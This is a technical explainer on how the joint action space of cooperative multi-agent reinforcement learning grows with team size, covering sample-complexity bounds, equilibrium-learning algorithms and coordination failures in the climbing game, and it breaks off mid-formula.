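# How the number of joint actions grows in cooperative multi-agent systems, and what that does to coordination

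## What a joint action space is and how fast it grows

A cooperative multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers that act in the same environment toward a shared goal. Examples include fleets of warehouse robots, networks of traffic lights, and teams of software assistants. The members act at the same time, so what happens next depends on the combination of their choices. Each new member multiplies the number of possible combinations by the number of options it has. Two machines with five options each can produce 25 combinations, while twenty can produce about 95 trillion.

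Much of the research on how such teams coordinate belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which decision-makers use a numerical score to improve by trial and error. For example, a few robots might fetch parcels in a warehouse whose floor is a grid of squares. The program that decides what one robot does is an agent. The state is the full situation at one moment, meaning where every robot stands and which parcels are still waiting. An action is one of the options open to a robot, and each robot here has five, since it can move in one of four directions or stay put. After all the robots have acted, the team receives a reward, say +10 for a delivery and −1 for every step. Every robot receives the same reward, whichever one made the delivery. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses this shared reward to define the cooperative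 case.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions: in this state, go east. A joint policy is a set of such rules, one per agent. To improve a policy, a learner usually estimates action values. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on, with later rewards counting for a little less than immediate ones. The best-known way of learning these numbers is Q-learning, which corrects its estimate after every step:

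$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) \qquad Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,y$$

Here $y$ is the target that the estimate moves towards, $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state and $b$ is any action available there. The number $\gamma$ discounts future rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose $\alpha = 0.25$, $\gamma = 0.9$, the old estimate is 4, the reward is −1 and the best value available in the new state is 10. The reward plus the discounted future value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the estimate moves a quarter of the way from 4 to 8, which gives 5. When one learner controls a whole team, the formula is the same, but $a$ and $b$ each stand for the actions all the robots take at once.

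### Counting the combinations

A joint action is one action from every agent, taken at the same time. For example, the first robot goes east while the second stays put and the third goes north. The joint action space is the set of all joint actions. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, write it as a product of the individual action sets, $\mathcal{A}_1 \times \mathcal{A}_2 \times \dots \times \mathcal{A}_n$. If each robot has five actions, two robots have 5 × 5 = 25 joint actions and three have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. In general, $n$ agents with $A$ actions each have $A^n$ joint actions. If the agents have different numbers of actions, the total is the product of those numbers, so a forklift with three actions and two carts with five give 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 joint actions.

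| Agents | Individual actions, added up (5 each) | Joint actions (5 each) | Joint actions (10 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| 5 | 25 | 3,125 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 50 | 9,765,625 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 100 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ | 10²⁰ |

The number of joint actions is $A^n$, where $n$ is the number of agents and $A$ is the number of actions each agent has. Doubling the actions multiplies this count by $2^n$, and doubling the agents multiplies it by $A^n$, so doubling the agents increases it more whenever each agent has more than two actions. For ten robots with five actions each, doubling the actions multiplies the count by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while doubling the robots squares the count, multiplying it by almost ten million. The number of actions can also change over time. When each action is a choice of task, as in the benchmark of *Coordination Matters* (2026), the count generally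 falls as the team assigns and finishes tasks.

The number of possible sequences of joint actions also grows exponentially with time. Over $T$ steps, a team of $n$ agents with $A$ actions each can produce $(A^n)^T = A^{nT}$ different sequences. If each robot has five actions, two robots acting for ten steps have $5^{20}$ possible sequences, which is also the number of joint actions twenty robots have in a single step.

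This growth with time is often easier to escape than the growth with agents. An action value already includes the future, so a team that can see the state has no need to compare whole sequences. It can keep one value for each pair of a state and a joint action, and look up the best joint action wherever it finds itself. The factor $T$ drops out of the exponent, while $A^n$ stays. (The escape closes when each agent sees only part of the situation and has to decide from its own history of observations, as in a standard puzzle known as the tiger problem.)

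### Four costs of a large joint action space

The term "scalability" is often used for four separate problems without distinguishing them: storing a value for every joint action, searching for the best one, trying enough of them to learn their values, and getting separate agents to choose matching parts of a joint action. A team can have serious trouble with one of these problems and very little with the others.

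The effect on storage is the easiest to quantify. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif, Hajji and colleagues (2026) trained two predators to chase two prey on a small grid, with five actions per animal. A single table for the predator team must hold 25 values for each state, one for each joint action, while a table for a predator that learns alone holds five. The state is the position of all four animals. On their 5×5 grid, obstacles leave 23 free squares, so there are 23⁴ or about 280,000 states, and the team table has about 7 million entries. On their 8×8 grid, there are about 11.3 million states and about 280 million entries. The team table is roughly 40 times larger on the 8×8 grid because there are more states, while the number of joint actions is still 25.

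Neural networks help with part of this problem because they can estimate values for states that weren't in their training data. But a Q-learning network usually has one output per action, so that a single pass computes all the values. A central learner for ten warehouse robots would need 9,765,625 outputs.

A learner that can evaluate any joint action may still have no quick way to find the best one. This search is also needed during learning, because the "max" in the Q-learning formula runs over every joint action at every update. Amato contrasts two ways of choosing. Checking every combination takes a number of evaluations equal to the product of the agents' action counts, while letting the agents choose in turn, each knowing the earlier choices, takes only the sum, which is 50 for ten robots. The Multi-Agent Transformer is a neural network that generates the agents' actions in turn like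 this. Every robot must know its predecessors' choices before it moves, so the team needs either a central computer or fast communication. The first robot's choice is also only as good as its estimate of how well the others will respond, and the network still has to learn that estimate from experience.

If the payoff of one combination gives no evidence about any other, the team has to try each one at least once to learn its payoff, and more often if luck affects the outcome. At one joint action per second, ten warehouse robots would need 113 days to try every combination once in a single state.

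In Atif and colleagues' experiments, predators had too little experience to try many joint actions, even though there were only 25. After 200,000 training episodes on the small grid, predators that acted as a unit had never tried the joint action their table rated best in 14 to 27% of their visits to a state. On the larger grid, this happened in 80 to 94% of visits. Untried actions were rated best because every value started at zero and most rewards were negative. On the small grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, predators that followed the best-rated joint action took 23.7 steps to capture the prey, compared with 40.8 for predators that each averaged the table over their partner's possible actions. On the larger grid, following the best-rated joint action made capture 6 to 15% slower in every setting. The number of joint actions was 25 on both grids, so it cannot explain why the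 rule did worse on the larger one. The likely reason is lack of experience, though the researchers did not test this directly.

Agents can fail to choose matching actions even when each has learned its own action values correctly. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a narrow aisle. They pass if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, but they block each other if one keeps right and the other left. Each robot correctly learns that left and right are equally good for it. It cannot tell from these values which side the other will take, and if both choose at random, they block each other half the time. Amato describes the general problem, in which several joint policies are equally good and agents with only individual values may choose parts of different ones. The aisle has only four joint actions, so they are easy to store and search, and further training to estimate the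 values would not help.

Larger teams are less likely to coordinate by chance. Ten robots choosing sides at random will all pick the same side once in 512 attempts on average, but the rule "keep right" solves the problem for ten robots as easily as for two. Conventions like this can also arise by accident. In the predator experiments, a common programming default broke ties by choosing the first action in the list, which was a move to the right, so agents that shared the default tended to move the same way. On the larger grid, breaking ties at random instead reversed which of two learning methods performed better in four of six settings. The shared tendency to move right looked like teamwork on one measure of how closely the agents' moves depended on each other, but the predators on that grid gained nothing from hunting as a pair.

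### Three ways to arrange learning and acting

Under central control, one decision-maker sees everything and chooses every agent's action. This turns the team into a single agent with $A^n$ actions. The matching problem disappears because one controller makes all the choices, but the other three problems remain in full. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of three robots with six actions each, where a central agent has 216 options at every step. They also point out that central control is sometimes impossible. For example, search-and-rescue robots may be unable to communicate with a coordinator.

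At the other extreme, in independent learning, each agent learns from its own experience and treats the others as part of its surroundings, so each of those three robots has six options to consider instead of 216. But as Albrecht and colleagues note, splitting the problem up creates the need to coordinate. What a robot learns about "go east" is an average over what its teammates were doing at the time, and that average shifts as they learn. The same action in the same state then leads to different results later because the others have changed, a problem called non-stationarity. Q-learning provably converges under mild conditions for a single agent that sees the whole state, but Amato calls it an open question what assumptions would guarantee convergence for independent Q-learners. The shared reward can also mislead an agent about its own actions. Maisonhaute and colleagues give an example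 in which two agents gather resources, and one walks away from a resource just as the other collects one. The first agent learns from the shared reward that walking away was a good idea.

The most common arrangement, centralized training with decentralized execution, is a compromise. The agents learn with shared information, typically in a simulator that exposes every agent's position and action, and then each acts on what it can observe. Some versions use a central evaluator, or critic, that assesses the whole team during training and is not used afterwards. Others use a factored value function, which builds the team's value from smaller parts that each involve one or a few agents, so that each agent can work out its own share of a good joint action. However, some payoff patterns can't be broken into such parts, and training with everyone's information still takes more computation as the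 team grows.

In the predator experiments, agents with a joint table did worse than independent learners, both as predators and as prey, even though the table gave them more information. The difference was statistically significant in 22 of 24 comparisons on the small grid and in all 24 on the larger one. The task was lenient for independent learners because one predator could catch prey alone, and the agents with the joint table averaged over their partner's possible actions instead of agreeing on a pair. Learning from a shared reward was a handicap in addition to the size of the table. When both teams used the same method and moved at equal speed on the small grid, Atif and colleagues traced 3.3 of the extra steps to the shared reward and 4.3 to the joint table.

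### Does the count predict the difficulty?

A team with more joint actions can be easier to coordinate. Suppose twenty robots with five actions each work in separate rooms, and the team's payoff is the total number of deliveries. They have about 95 trillion joint actions, but no robot affects any other, so the best joint action combines each robot's own best action, and 100 numbers describe every payoff the team can get. The two robots in the aisle have only four joint actions, but they can block each other indefinitely.

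These toy cases were chosen to make the point, but Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of real benchmarks in their survey, *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks*. They argue that difficulty depends not only on the size of the joint spaces but also on how strongly the agents rely on one another, how much they must communicate and how varied their abilities are. This, they say, is why some benchmarks with few agents are harder to scale up than others with many. They treat scaling to longer tasks as a separate problem from scaling to larger teams, with its own difficulties, such as rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them.

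It is unclear whether the number of joint actions itself predicts how hard coordination is. The two may appear linked only because agents in larger teams tend to depend more on one another's actions. The number is most likely to matter when the payoffs of different joint actions are unrelated, so that trying one combination reveals nothing about the others.

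## A team choosing among unrelated options: how many trials are needed

We can say fairly precisely how many trials a team needs when the payoff of one joint action gives no information about the payoff of another. Xu, Nguyen and Chang (2026), in *The Price of Decentralization in Top-K Arm Identification*, study this case as a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards. In every round, each of $n$ agents picks one of $A$ actions, and the team receives a noisy reward for the combination. No state carries over between rounds. Each of the $A^n$ joint actions has its own average reward, and the team has to find the best one, or the best few.

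One of their examples is drug screening. Suppose two laboratories each choose one ingredient of a treatment from five drugs, which makes 25 possible pairs. Two drugs that are safe separately may be toxic together, so the laboratories could test 24 of the pairs and still not know whether the 25th is safe.

### Why every combination needs its own trials

If individual rewards typically vary by about 1 around their average, the mean of $k$ trials is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{k}$. Detecting a difference of 0.1 therefore takes on the order of 100 trials, and detecting a difference of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000. In general, the number of trials is proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference to be detected, called the gap. For a team that wants only the best joint action, the gap of the best action is the difference between its average reward and the second-best action's,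 and the gap of any other action is the difference between its average reward and the best action's.

Adding this up over all the joint actions gives the total. Xu and colleagues describe a method that finds the right answer with probability at least $1-\delta$, in a number of rounds of the order of

$$\sum_{a} \frac{\log(A^n/\delta)}{\Delta_a^2}$$

The sum runs over every joint action $a$. The logarithm is there because any of the $A^n$ estimates could be far off by chance. It grows only linearly with the number of agents, so the exponential growth comes from the number of terms in the sum.

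Suppose each agent has five actions and every gap is 0.1, so that each joint action contributes 100 trials before the logarithm. Two agents need 25 × 100 = 2,500 trials. Ten agents need 9,765,625 × 100, or about 977 million, which at one trial per second would take 31 years. (With an error probability of 5%, the logarithm multiplies the first figure by about 6 and the second by about 19.)

A cleverer method could not avoid this growth. Xu and colleagues prove that any method that is right with probability $1-\delta$ needs, on average, at least

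$$2\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\,\sum_a \frac{1}{\Delta_a^2}$$

trials. To see why, take a joint action that falls 0.1 short of the best, and imagine a second world that differs only in that this joint action is slightly better than all the others. The right answer is different in the two worlds, but trials of every other joint action look the same in both. Only trials of this one can tell the worlds apart, and it takes a number proportional to $1/\Delta^2$ to do so reliably. The same argument applies to each joint action in turn, and a trial of one cannot stand in for a trial of another. With an error probability of 5%, the minimum in the example is about 10,600 trials for two agents and 4.1 billion for ten.

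Larger gaps reduce the number of trials only up to a point. If all average rewards lie between 0 and 1, no gap exceeds 1, so the sum is never smaller than $A^n$. Accepting any joint action within a fixed distance of the best removes the need to separate near-ties, but the number of trials needed for a guarantee still grows with $A^n$. Looking instead for a joint action in the top 1% can take far fewer trials. Among 300 joint actions drawn at random, at least one is in the top 1% about 95% of the time, however many there are altogether. But that action may be worth far less than the best one.

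### What the agents need to see

So far, a central controller could do all the learning. Xu and colleagues also study separate learning agents that can agree on a plan beforehand but cannot communicate once the trials begin. They compare three cases, which differ in what each agent sees.

Suppose both laboratories see the same test result, but neither sees which drug the other used. Before starting, they agree on an ordered list of all 25 pairs to work through, so each knows which drug the other should be using in every round. Because both see the same results, they calculate the same averages and drop a bad pair in the same round without exchanging a message. The bound is therefore the same as for a central controller that sees everything. The plan depends on every agent keeping its place in the list. If one laboratory skipped a line, both would record later results under the wrong pairs,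 and neither would have a direct way to notice.

Now suppose the laboratories can see each other's drugs, but each runs its own test and gets its own noisy result. Their averages differ, so one may be ready to drop a pair before the other. It can signal this by deliberately using the wrong drug when the list reaches that pair, and both then drop the pair. Each signal uses one trial. The team also needs more trials because every agent's estimates now have to be right, instead of one common set, which adds $\log n$ to the logarithm. For ten agents with five actions and an error probability of 5%, the logarithm rises from 19.1 to 21.4, so the team needs about 12% more trials.

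If the agents see neither each other's actions nor each other's rewards, they cannot signal. They have to keep working through the full list, because an agent that skipped a pair would spoil the others' data without their knowing. Each agent also doubles its margin of error to make sure its answer matches everyone else's, which takes four times as many trials. No agent can tell when the slowest one has finished, though a single yes-or-no message from each at the end would solve that.

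The fourfold figure understates how many trials are needed in practice. In a simulation with 24 joint actions, agents with shared rewards and agents with visible actions both took between 82,000 and 88,000 rounds. Agents with neither took about 1.3 million, roughly 15 times as many, although this figure comes from only four runs. The factor of four accounts for the wider margin of error, but not for the fixed list, which makes the agents test hopeless joint actions as often as promising ones.

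In another simulation, teams of two to five agents with three actions each had 24,000 rounds to find the three best joint actions. Teams of two or three almost always succeeded. A team of five has 243 joint actions, which leaves about 99 rounds for each. For this team, the error rate was at most 7% with shared rewards, about 65% when the agents saw neither actions nor rewards, and 98% when they saw actions but had private rewards. Seeing the actions raised the error rate because a mistaken signal from any one agent removes a good joint action for the whole team.

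Even so, enlarging the team increases the number of trials more. In theory, hiding everything from the agents multiplies the number of trials by about four, while adding an agent with five actions multiplies it by five.

### When the payoffs add up

The count falls dramatically if each agent's action contributes a fixed amount to the reward, whatever the others do. This was the situation of the twenty robots delivering parcels in separate rooms. In symbols, the average reward of a joint action is

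$$\mu(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \theta_1(a_1) + \theta_2(a_2) + \dots + \theta_n(a_n)$$

where $\theta_i(a_i)$ is the contribution of agent $i$'s action. The team can then work out the value of joint actions it has never tried. It picks one joint action as a reference and changes one agent's action at a time. Suppose the reference is worth 0.4, changing the first agent's action raises this to 0.5, and changing the second agent's action instead raises it to 0.7. Making both changes must give 0.5 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.8.

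Ten agents with five actions each need to test only about 50 joint actions in this way, instead of all 9,765,625. Each must be tested more often, because adding up many estimates also adds up their errors. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the number of trials of order $n^3 A \log(nA/\delta)/\Delta^2$. If the gaps are 0.1 and we ignore the logarithm, this is 500,000 trials, compared with 977 million for testing every joint action.

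If the team wants only the single best joint action, it can use even fewer trials by having all the agents choose at random in every round. Each agent then averages the rewards that came with each of its own actions. The other agents' contributions are the same on average whichever action it took, so they cancel when it compares its actions, and every round provides evidence about all the agents. The bound on the number of trials is then of the order of $A\log(nA/\delta)/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest lead that any agent's best action has over its second best. This is 500 trials if we ignore the logarithm. The number of agents affects only the logarithm. Xu and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows with $A/\Delta^2$.

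The proof leaves out the error that arises because the other agents' contributions cancel only on average. Over a limited number of rounds, the leftover variation grows with the team unless the total reward stays within fixed limits. Estimating all the contributions together by ordinary least squares should remove most of this variation. Either way, the number of trials needed grows far more slowly than exponentially with team size.

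This shortcut works only if the contributions are additive. If the two changes in the example were drugs that are toxic together, the calculation would still give 0.8, and a team that tested only one change at a time would never discover the mistake. Factored value functions apply a looser version of the same idea to multi-step problems.

### Learning an equilibrium separately

Another line of research avoids an exponential number of trials without assuming anything about how payoffs are related. Researchers in this area call the dependence on the number of joint actions the "curse of multiagency" and describe several algorithms that "break" it. They study Markov games, which have states and several steps. Each agent may have its own reward, so a team with a shared reward is a special case. The number of trials needed depends on the number of states $S$, the number of steps $H$ in an episode,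 and the allowed error $\varepsilon$.

The obvious approach is to sample every joint action equally often in every state and then solve the estimated game. According to Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, this takes on the order of $H^4 S \prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where $A_i$ is the number of actions agent $i$ has and $\prod_i A_i$ is the number of joint actions. The newer algorithms replace this product with the sum or the maximum of the agents' action counts.

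What they find is an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents choose independently, and none of them can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a looser version that allows the agents to coordinate through shared randomness. It is a probability distribution $\pi$ over joint actions, and for a single decision it has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r_i(a)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big]$$

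for every agent $i$ and every action $a_i'$ it could take. The left side is what agent $i$ earns on average by following the plan. The right side is what it would earn by always taking $a_i'$ while the others, whose actions are written $a_{-i}$, followed the plan. For example, the two robots that meet in a narrow aisle could share a coin toss: heads, both keep left; tails, both keep right. They always pass. A robot that ignored the coin and always kept left would be blocked half the time, so neither gains by leaving the plan.

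This condition compares the plan only with each agent's own fixed actions. Ten agents with five actions each have 50 comparisons, and each agent can handle its own five by keeping its regret low. Regret is the difference between what the agent earned and what it would have earned by repeating its best single action in every round, against the same moves by the others. No-regret algorithms gradually shift probability towards actions that have done well, and they guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the others do. The guarantee therefore holds even when the other agents are learning too, which creates the non-stationarity that undermines ordinary independent Q-learning.

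To turn low regret into an equilibrium, the agents pick one past round at random, the same one for all, and replay their policies from it. An agent's gain from switching to a fixed action is then exactly its average regret. With $A_i$ actions, bringing this below $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $A_i/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. All the agents learn during the same rounds, so the agent with the most actions determines how many the team needs. For ten agents with five actions each and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 500 rounds. The agents need to replay a past round because, as *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) points out, only the overall record of play approaches the set of equilibria, while the actions themselves may cycle.

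*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to games with many states. Each agent keeps one value per state and step, the total reward it expects from there on, instead of values for joint actions. A separate no-regret algorithm for each state and step chooses the agent's actions. The agents train without seeing each other's actions. Before acting on what they have learned, they share one random number so that they all replay the same past policies. Training takes on the order of $H^5 S \max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

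*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) presents Q-FTRL, which relies on a simulator that can start from any state and joint action. In each round, each agent in turn tries each of its actions in every state, while the simulator draws the other agents' actions from their current policies. For ten agents with five actions each, one round takes 50 samples per state instead of one for each of the 9,765,625 joint actions. The total number of samples is on the order of $H^4 S \sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$, which grows more slowly with episode length $H$ than V-learning's total.

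No method can make the number of trials grow more slowly than the largest individual action count. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) explains this for two agents. If one has only a single action, the other faces an ordinary single-agent problem, which has a known minimum number of trials. Chen and colleagues conjecture that Q-FTRL's sum could be reduced to the largest individual count, but nobody has yet proved it.

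Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, obtains a similar result for agents that plan for the worst case. Each agent judges a policy by the lowest reward it could bring if the real environment differed from the simulator by up to a set amount. This makes it harder to learn against the others' average behaviour. Suppose two equally likely joint actions lead to states worth 0 and 1, and the worst case can move a probability of 0.5 to the bad state. The worst cases of the two actions are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. But if the agent first averages the actions into a fifty-fifty chance of each state, the worst case is 0. A single sample is therefore not enough to estimate an action's worth without bias, so Wang's algorithm draws a batch of samples for the same joint action each time, and all the agents learn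 from that batch.

Wang's method needs on the order of $S\max_i A_i H^5 D^4/\varepsilon^4$ trials, where $D$ is at most $H$ and shrinks when every agent allows for larger differences. An earlier method needs $S H^3 D \prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$. With ten steps, $D = 10$, a tolerance of 0.1 and five actions per agent, Wang's method needs fewer trials only if there are at least twelve agents.

The table gives the part of each count that comes from the actions alone, without the factors for states, steps and accuracy.

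| Method | What it finds | Dependence on actions | Ten agents, five actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, unrelated rewards | Best joint action | Product | 9,765,625 |
| Xu and colleagues, additive rewards | Best joint action | One agent's actions | 5 |
| Sampling every joint action equally | Equilibrium | Product | 9,765,625 |
| Q-FTRL | Coarse correlated equilibrium | Sum | 50 |
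| V-learning | Coarse correlated equilibrium | Largest | 5 |
| Wang's method | Worst-case version of the same | Largest | 5 |

### An equilibrium is not the team optimum

These small counts don't contradict the exponential minimum for unrelated rewards, because they are for finding an equilibrium rather than the team optimum, which is the joint action with the highest shared reward. The team optimum is always an equilibrium, but other equilibria can be much worse.

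Suppose a combination lock has ten dials, each with five positions and controlled by its own agent. The team receives 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't, and only one of the 9,765,625 joint actions opens it. Whenever two or more dials are wrong, no agent can open the lock by turning its own dial, so the joint action is an equilibrium. There are 9,765,584 of these equilibria, and they all give a reward of 0. Agents that turn their dials at random are also very close to a coarse correlated equilibrium before they have run any trials, because none of them could raise the chance of success by even one in two million by always choosing the same position. A learner that only needs to be within 0.1 of such an equilibrium could therefore stop without running a trial, but opening the lock requires trying about half of the combinations on average.

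Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, explicitly score a solution by adding up what each agent could gain by deviating from it, not by the size of the reward itself. The two robots in the aisle show the same problem. If each picks a side at random, neither can do better by changing only its own choice. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) gives a two-agent example in which the difference between an equilibrium and the team optimum can be made arbitrarily large.

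A shared reward makes an approximate Nash equilibrium easier to find. Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, note that when agents have different rewards, finding one can take exponentially many trials, even with only two actions per agent and no noise. For teams with a shared reward, they give a method whose number of trials depends on the sum of the agents' action counts. It finds each agent's best response in turn while holding the other agents' policies fixed, then adopts the change that helps most. It repeats this until no single agent's change brings a worthwhile improvement. The method must eventually stop because each change raises the shared reward, which has an upper limit. With the lock, though, there is usually no single agent's change that helps at the start, so the method stops there.

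Some methods guarantee the team optimum. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a 2003 method by Xiaofeng Wang and Tuomas Sandholm that almost surely converges to the best equilibrium in any game with a shared reward. The method eliminates joint actions with lower values. If payoffs are unrelated, it needs evidence about every joint action, so the minimum number of trials still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

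The word "break" is therefore accurate for equilibria, but not for the team optimum when payoffs are unrelated. When rewards are additive, each agent's best action is the same whatever the others do, so every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a team optimum. Errors can still add up, since if ten agents each fall 0.1 short, the team falls 1 short. Many games lie between these extremes. In the climbing game, for example, learners often settle on a poor equilibrium although a better one exists.

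## The climbing game with more players

The climbing game has only nine joint actions, so a team could try them all in nine rounds, but agents that learn separately tend to miss the best one. Claus and Boutilier (1998) introduced the game in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, and researchers still test new methods on it, for example in *QSIM* (2026).

Two agents each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table. The actions are named high, middle and low after what the team earns when both agents choose the same one.

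| | Column agent: high | Column agent: middle | Column agent: low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent: high | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row agent: middle | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row agent: low | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The team optimum is 11, which requires both agents to choose high. If one chooses high and the other middle, the team loses 30.

### From 5 to 6 to 7

Independent learners judge each action by its average payoff. Early in training, the partner chooses more or less at random, so the row agent's averages are

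$$\text{high: } \frac{11-30+0}{3} = -6.3 \qquad \text{middle: } \frac{-30+7+6}{3} = -5.7 \qquad \text{low: } \frac{0+0+5}{3} = 1.7$$

The column agent's averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, which differ from the row agent's because the table isn't symmetric. Both agents therefore start to favour low, and the team earns 5.

While the column agent stays on low, the row agent can get 6 by choosing middle, so it switches. The column agent can now get 7 by choosing middle as well, so it switches too. The climb ends there because if either agent moved to high alone, the payoff would drop to −30, and moving back to low would also lower it. Claus and Boutilier's simulated agents followed this route in runs of about 2,500 rounds.

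Each step helps only once the partner has become predictable. Suppose an agent usually plays its favourite action and otherwise picks one of the three at random. The row agent gains from moving to middle only if the column agent picks at random in fewer than 12% of rounds, because the team loses 30 whenever high meets middle. The column agent gains from its own move only if the row agent picks at random in fewer than about 8%. But as the agents explore less, they become less likely to try high together, and a few lucky rounds would not be enough to make them switch. Once the team is earning 7, high becomes the row agent's best choice only if the column agent chooses high more than 73% of the time and middle otherwise. The column agent needs the row agent to choose high more than 77% of the time.

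Claus and Boutilier argue that the agents will almost surely reach an equilibrium if exploration and the learning rate decrease suitably over time. It may not be the best equilibrium, and small changes to the payoffs can change which one the agents reach. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a similar game in which matching choices pay 10, 6 and 4. In that game, neither agent can raise the payoff by moving from low to middle alone, so agents that start by favouring low stay there and earn 4.

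Researchers call this effect relative overgeneralization. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) defines it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium because their actions in it do better when the partners act arbitrarily. Garrido-Merchán points to the spread of the payoffs, because averaging hurts an action with very good and very bad outcomes far more than a cautious one. The problem is also called a shadowed equilibrium, meaning that a safer action hides the optimum. In *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems* (2007), Fulda and Ventura explain that the reward depends on the joint action, but the agent records it under its own action alone. The agent therefore cannot tell the 11 apart from the −30.

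### Seeing the partner's choice is not enough

Letting the agents see each other's actions did not change performance much in Claus and Boutilier's experiments. They compared independent learners with "joint action learners", which store a value for each of the nine joint actions. A joint action learner can learn that the reward is 11 when both agents choose high. But it still chooses alone, so it weights the stored values by how often its partner has chosen each action, and ends up with roughly the same averages as an independent learner. The predators that averaged a joint table over their partner's possible moves had the same problem.

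A central critic, which evaluates the whole team during training, doesn't solve the problem either. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the climbing game to show that a central critic gives each agent the same expected update as a separate critic for that agent would. The central critic assigns a value to each joint action, but each agent's update still averages over the actions its partner actually takes. A central controller avoids this because it can make both agents more likely to play high together without also raising the probability of high with middle.

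Separate agents can also reach 11 if they are optimistic. When payoffs involve no luck, each agent can value an action by the best payoff it has received from it instead of the average. The row agent's values become 11, 7 and 5, the column agent's become 11, 7 and 6, and both choose high. Garrido-Merchán describes milder versions, in which agents raise their estimates faster than they lower them or ignore some of their worst results. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that an optimistic method reached the optimum of the climbing game, while the same method without optimism stopped at a worse solution.

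Optimism misleads agents when payoffs are noisy, because one lucky result can make a bad action look good indefinitely. It also doesn't help agents choose between two optimal joint actions. Claus and Boutilier's penalty game has two such joint actions, each with a payoff of 10, and the agents receive a penalty if they each choose their part of a different one. Purely optimistic agents did badly here. Agents that also considered how likely their partner was to match them reached an optimum every time, though Claus and Boutilier call these experiments preliminary.

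In *CURO*, Shi and Liu (2022) change the training instead. They first train the agents on versions of the task with altered rewards, then transfer what the agents learned to the original task. With this training, three existing methods overcame severe relative overgeneralization.

### Adding players

Suppose the best payoff requires every agent to choose high, and each agent does so independently with probability $q$. In a team of $N$ agents, the chance that all of an agent's teammates choose high is $q^{N-1}$. If $q$ is 0.9, the chance is 90% for two agents, 39% for ten and 14% for twenty. If an agent needs to be 77% sure that all its teammates will choose high, as the column agent did, then each of nine teammates has to choose high about 97% of the time.

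Extra players can also stop the climb earlier. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a three-agent version of the game with 27 joint actions. Low again gives every agent the best average payoff against random partners, so the team starts at 5. One agent can then raise the payoff to 6 by switching to middle. The other two would then have to switch to middle together to reach 7, because the payoff falls to 0 if only one of them does. So the team gets stuck at 6, one step earlier than the two-agent team.

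Such simultaneous switches quickly become rare as agents are added. Suppose each agent picks one of three actions at random in 10% of rounds and otherwise avoids high. Two agents will both try high about once in 900 rounds, three agents about once in 27,000, and six about once in 729 million. Optimistic agents face this problem too, since they can't remember a payoff they have never received. Even if ten agents always choose at random, they will all choose high only once in 59,049 rounds on average.

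*The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2019) uses a six-agent version with 729 joint actions. The team gets 6 if everyone chooses high, 3 if nobody does, and nothing if only some do. With teammates who choose at random, high earns an average of $6 \times (1/3)^5$, or about 0.025, while either of the other actions earns $3 \times (2/3)^5$, or about 0.4, 16 times as much. With the same payoffs and only two agents, the averages would be equal, and each additional agent doubles the ratio between them.

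However, the safer actions in this game also depend on agreement, since they give a reward only if nobody chooses high. Adding agents makes high look worse at the start, but for a team of any size, high is still an agent's best choice if it expects each of its teammates to choose high more than half the time.

Most joint actions in the six-agent game are equilibria. In 460 of them, between two and four agents choose high and the team earns nothing, but no agent can change this alone. In another 64, nobody chooses high and the team earns 3. Only one equilibrium pays 6. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *MESA*, study how long a learner takes to identify the best joint action in games with these payoff groups. For two agents, they prove that a learner that samples joint actions uniformly needs a number of steps at least proportional to

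$$\frac{\text{number of joint actions}}{\delta}$$

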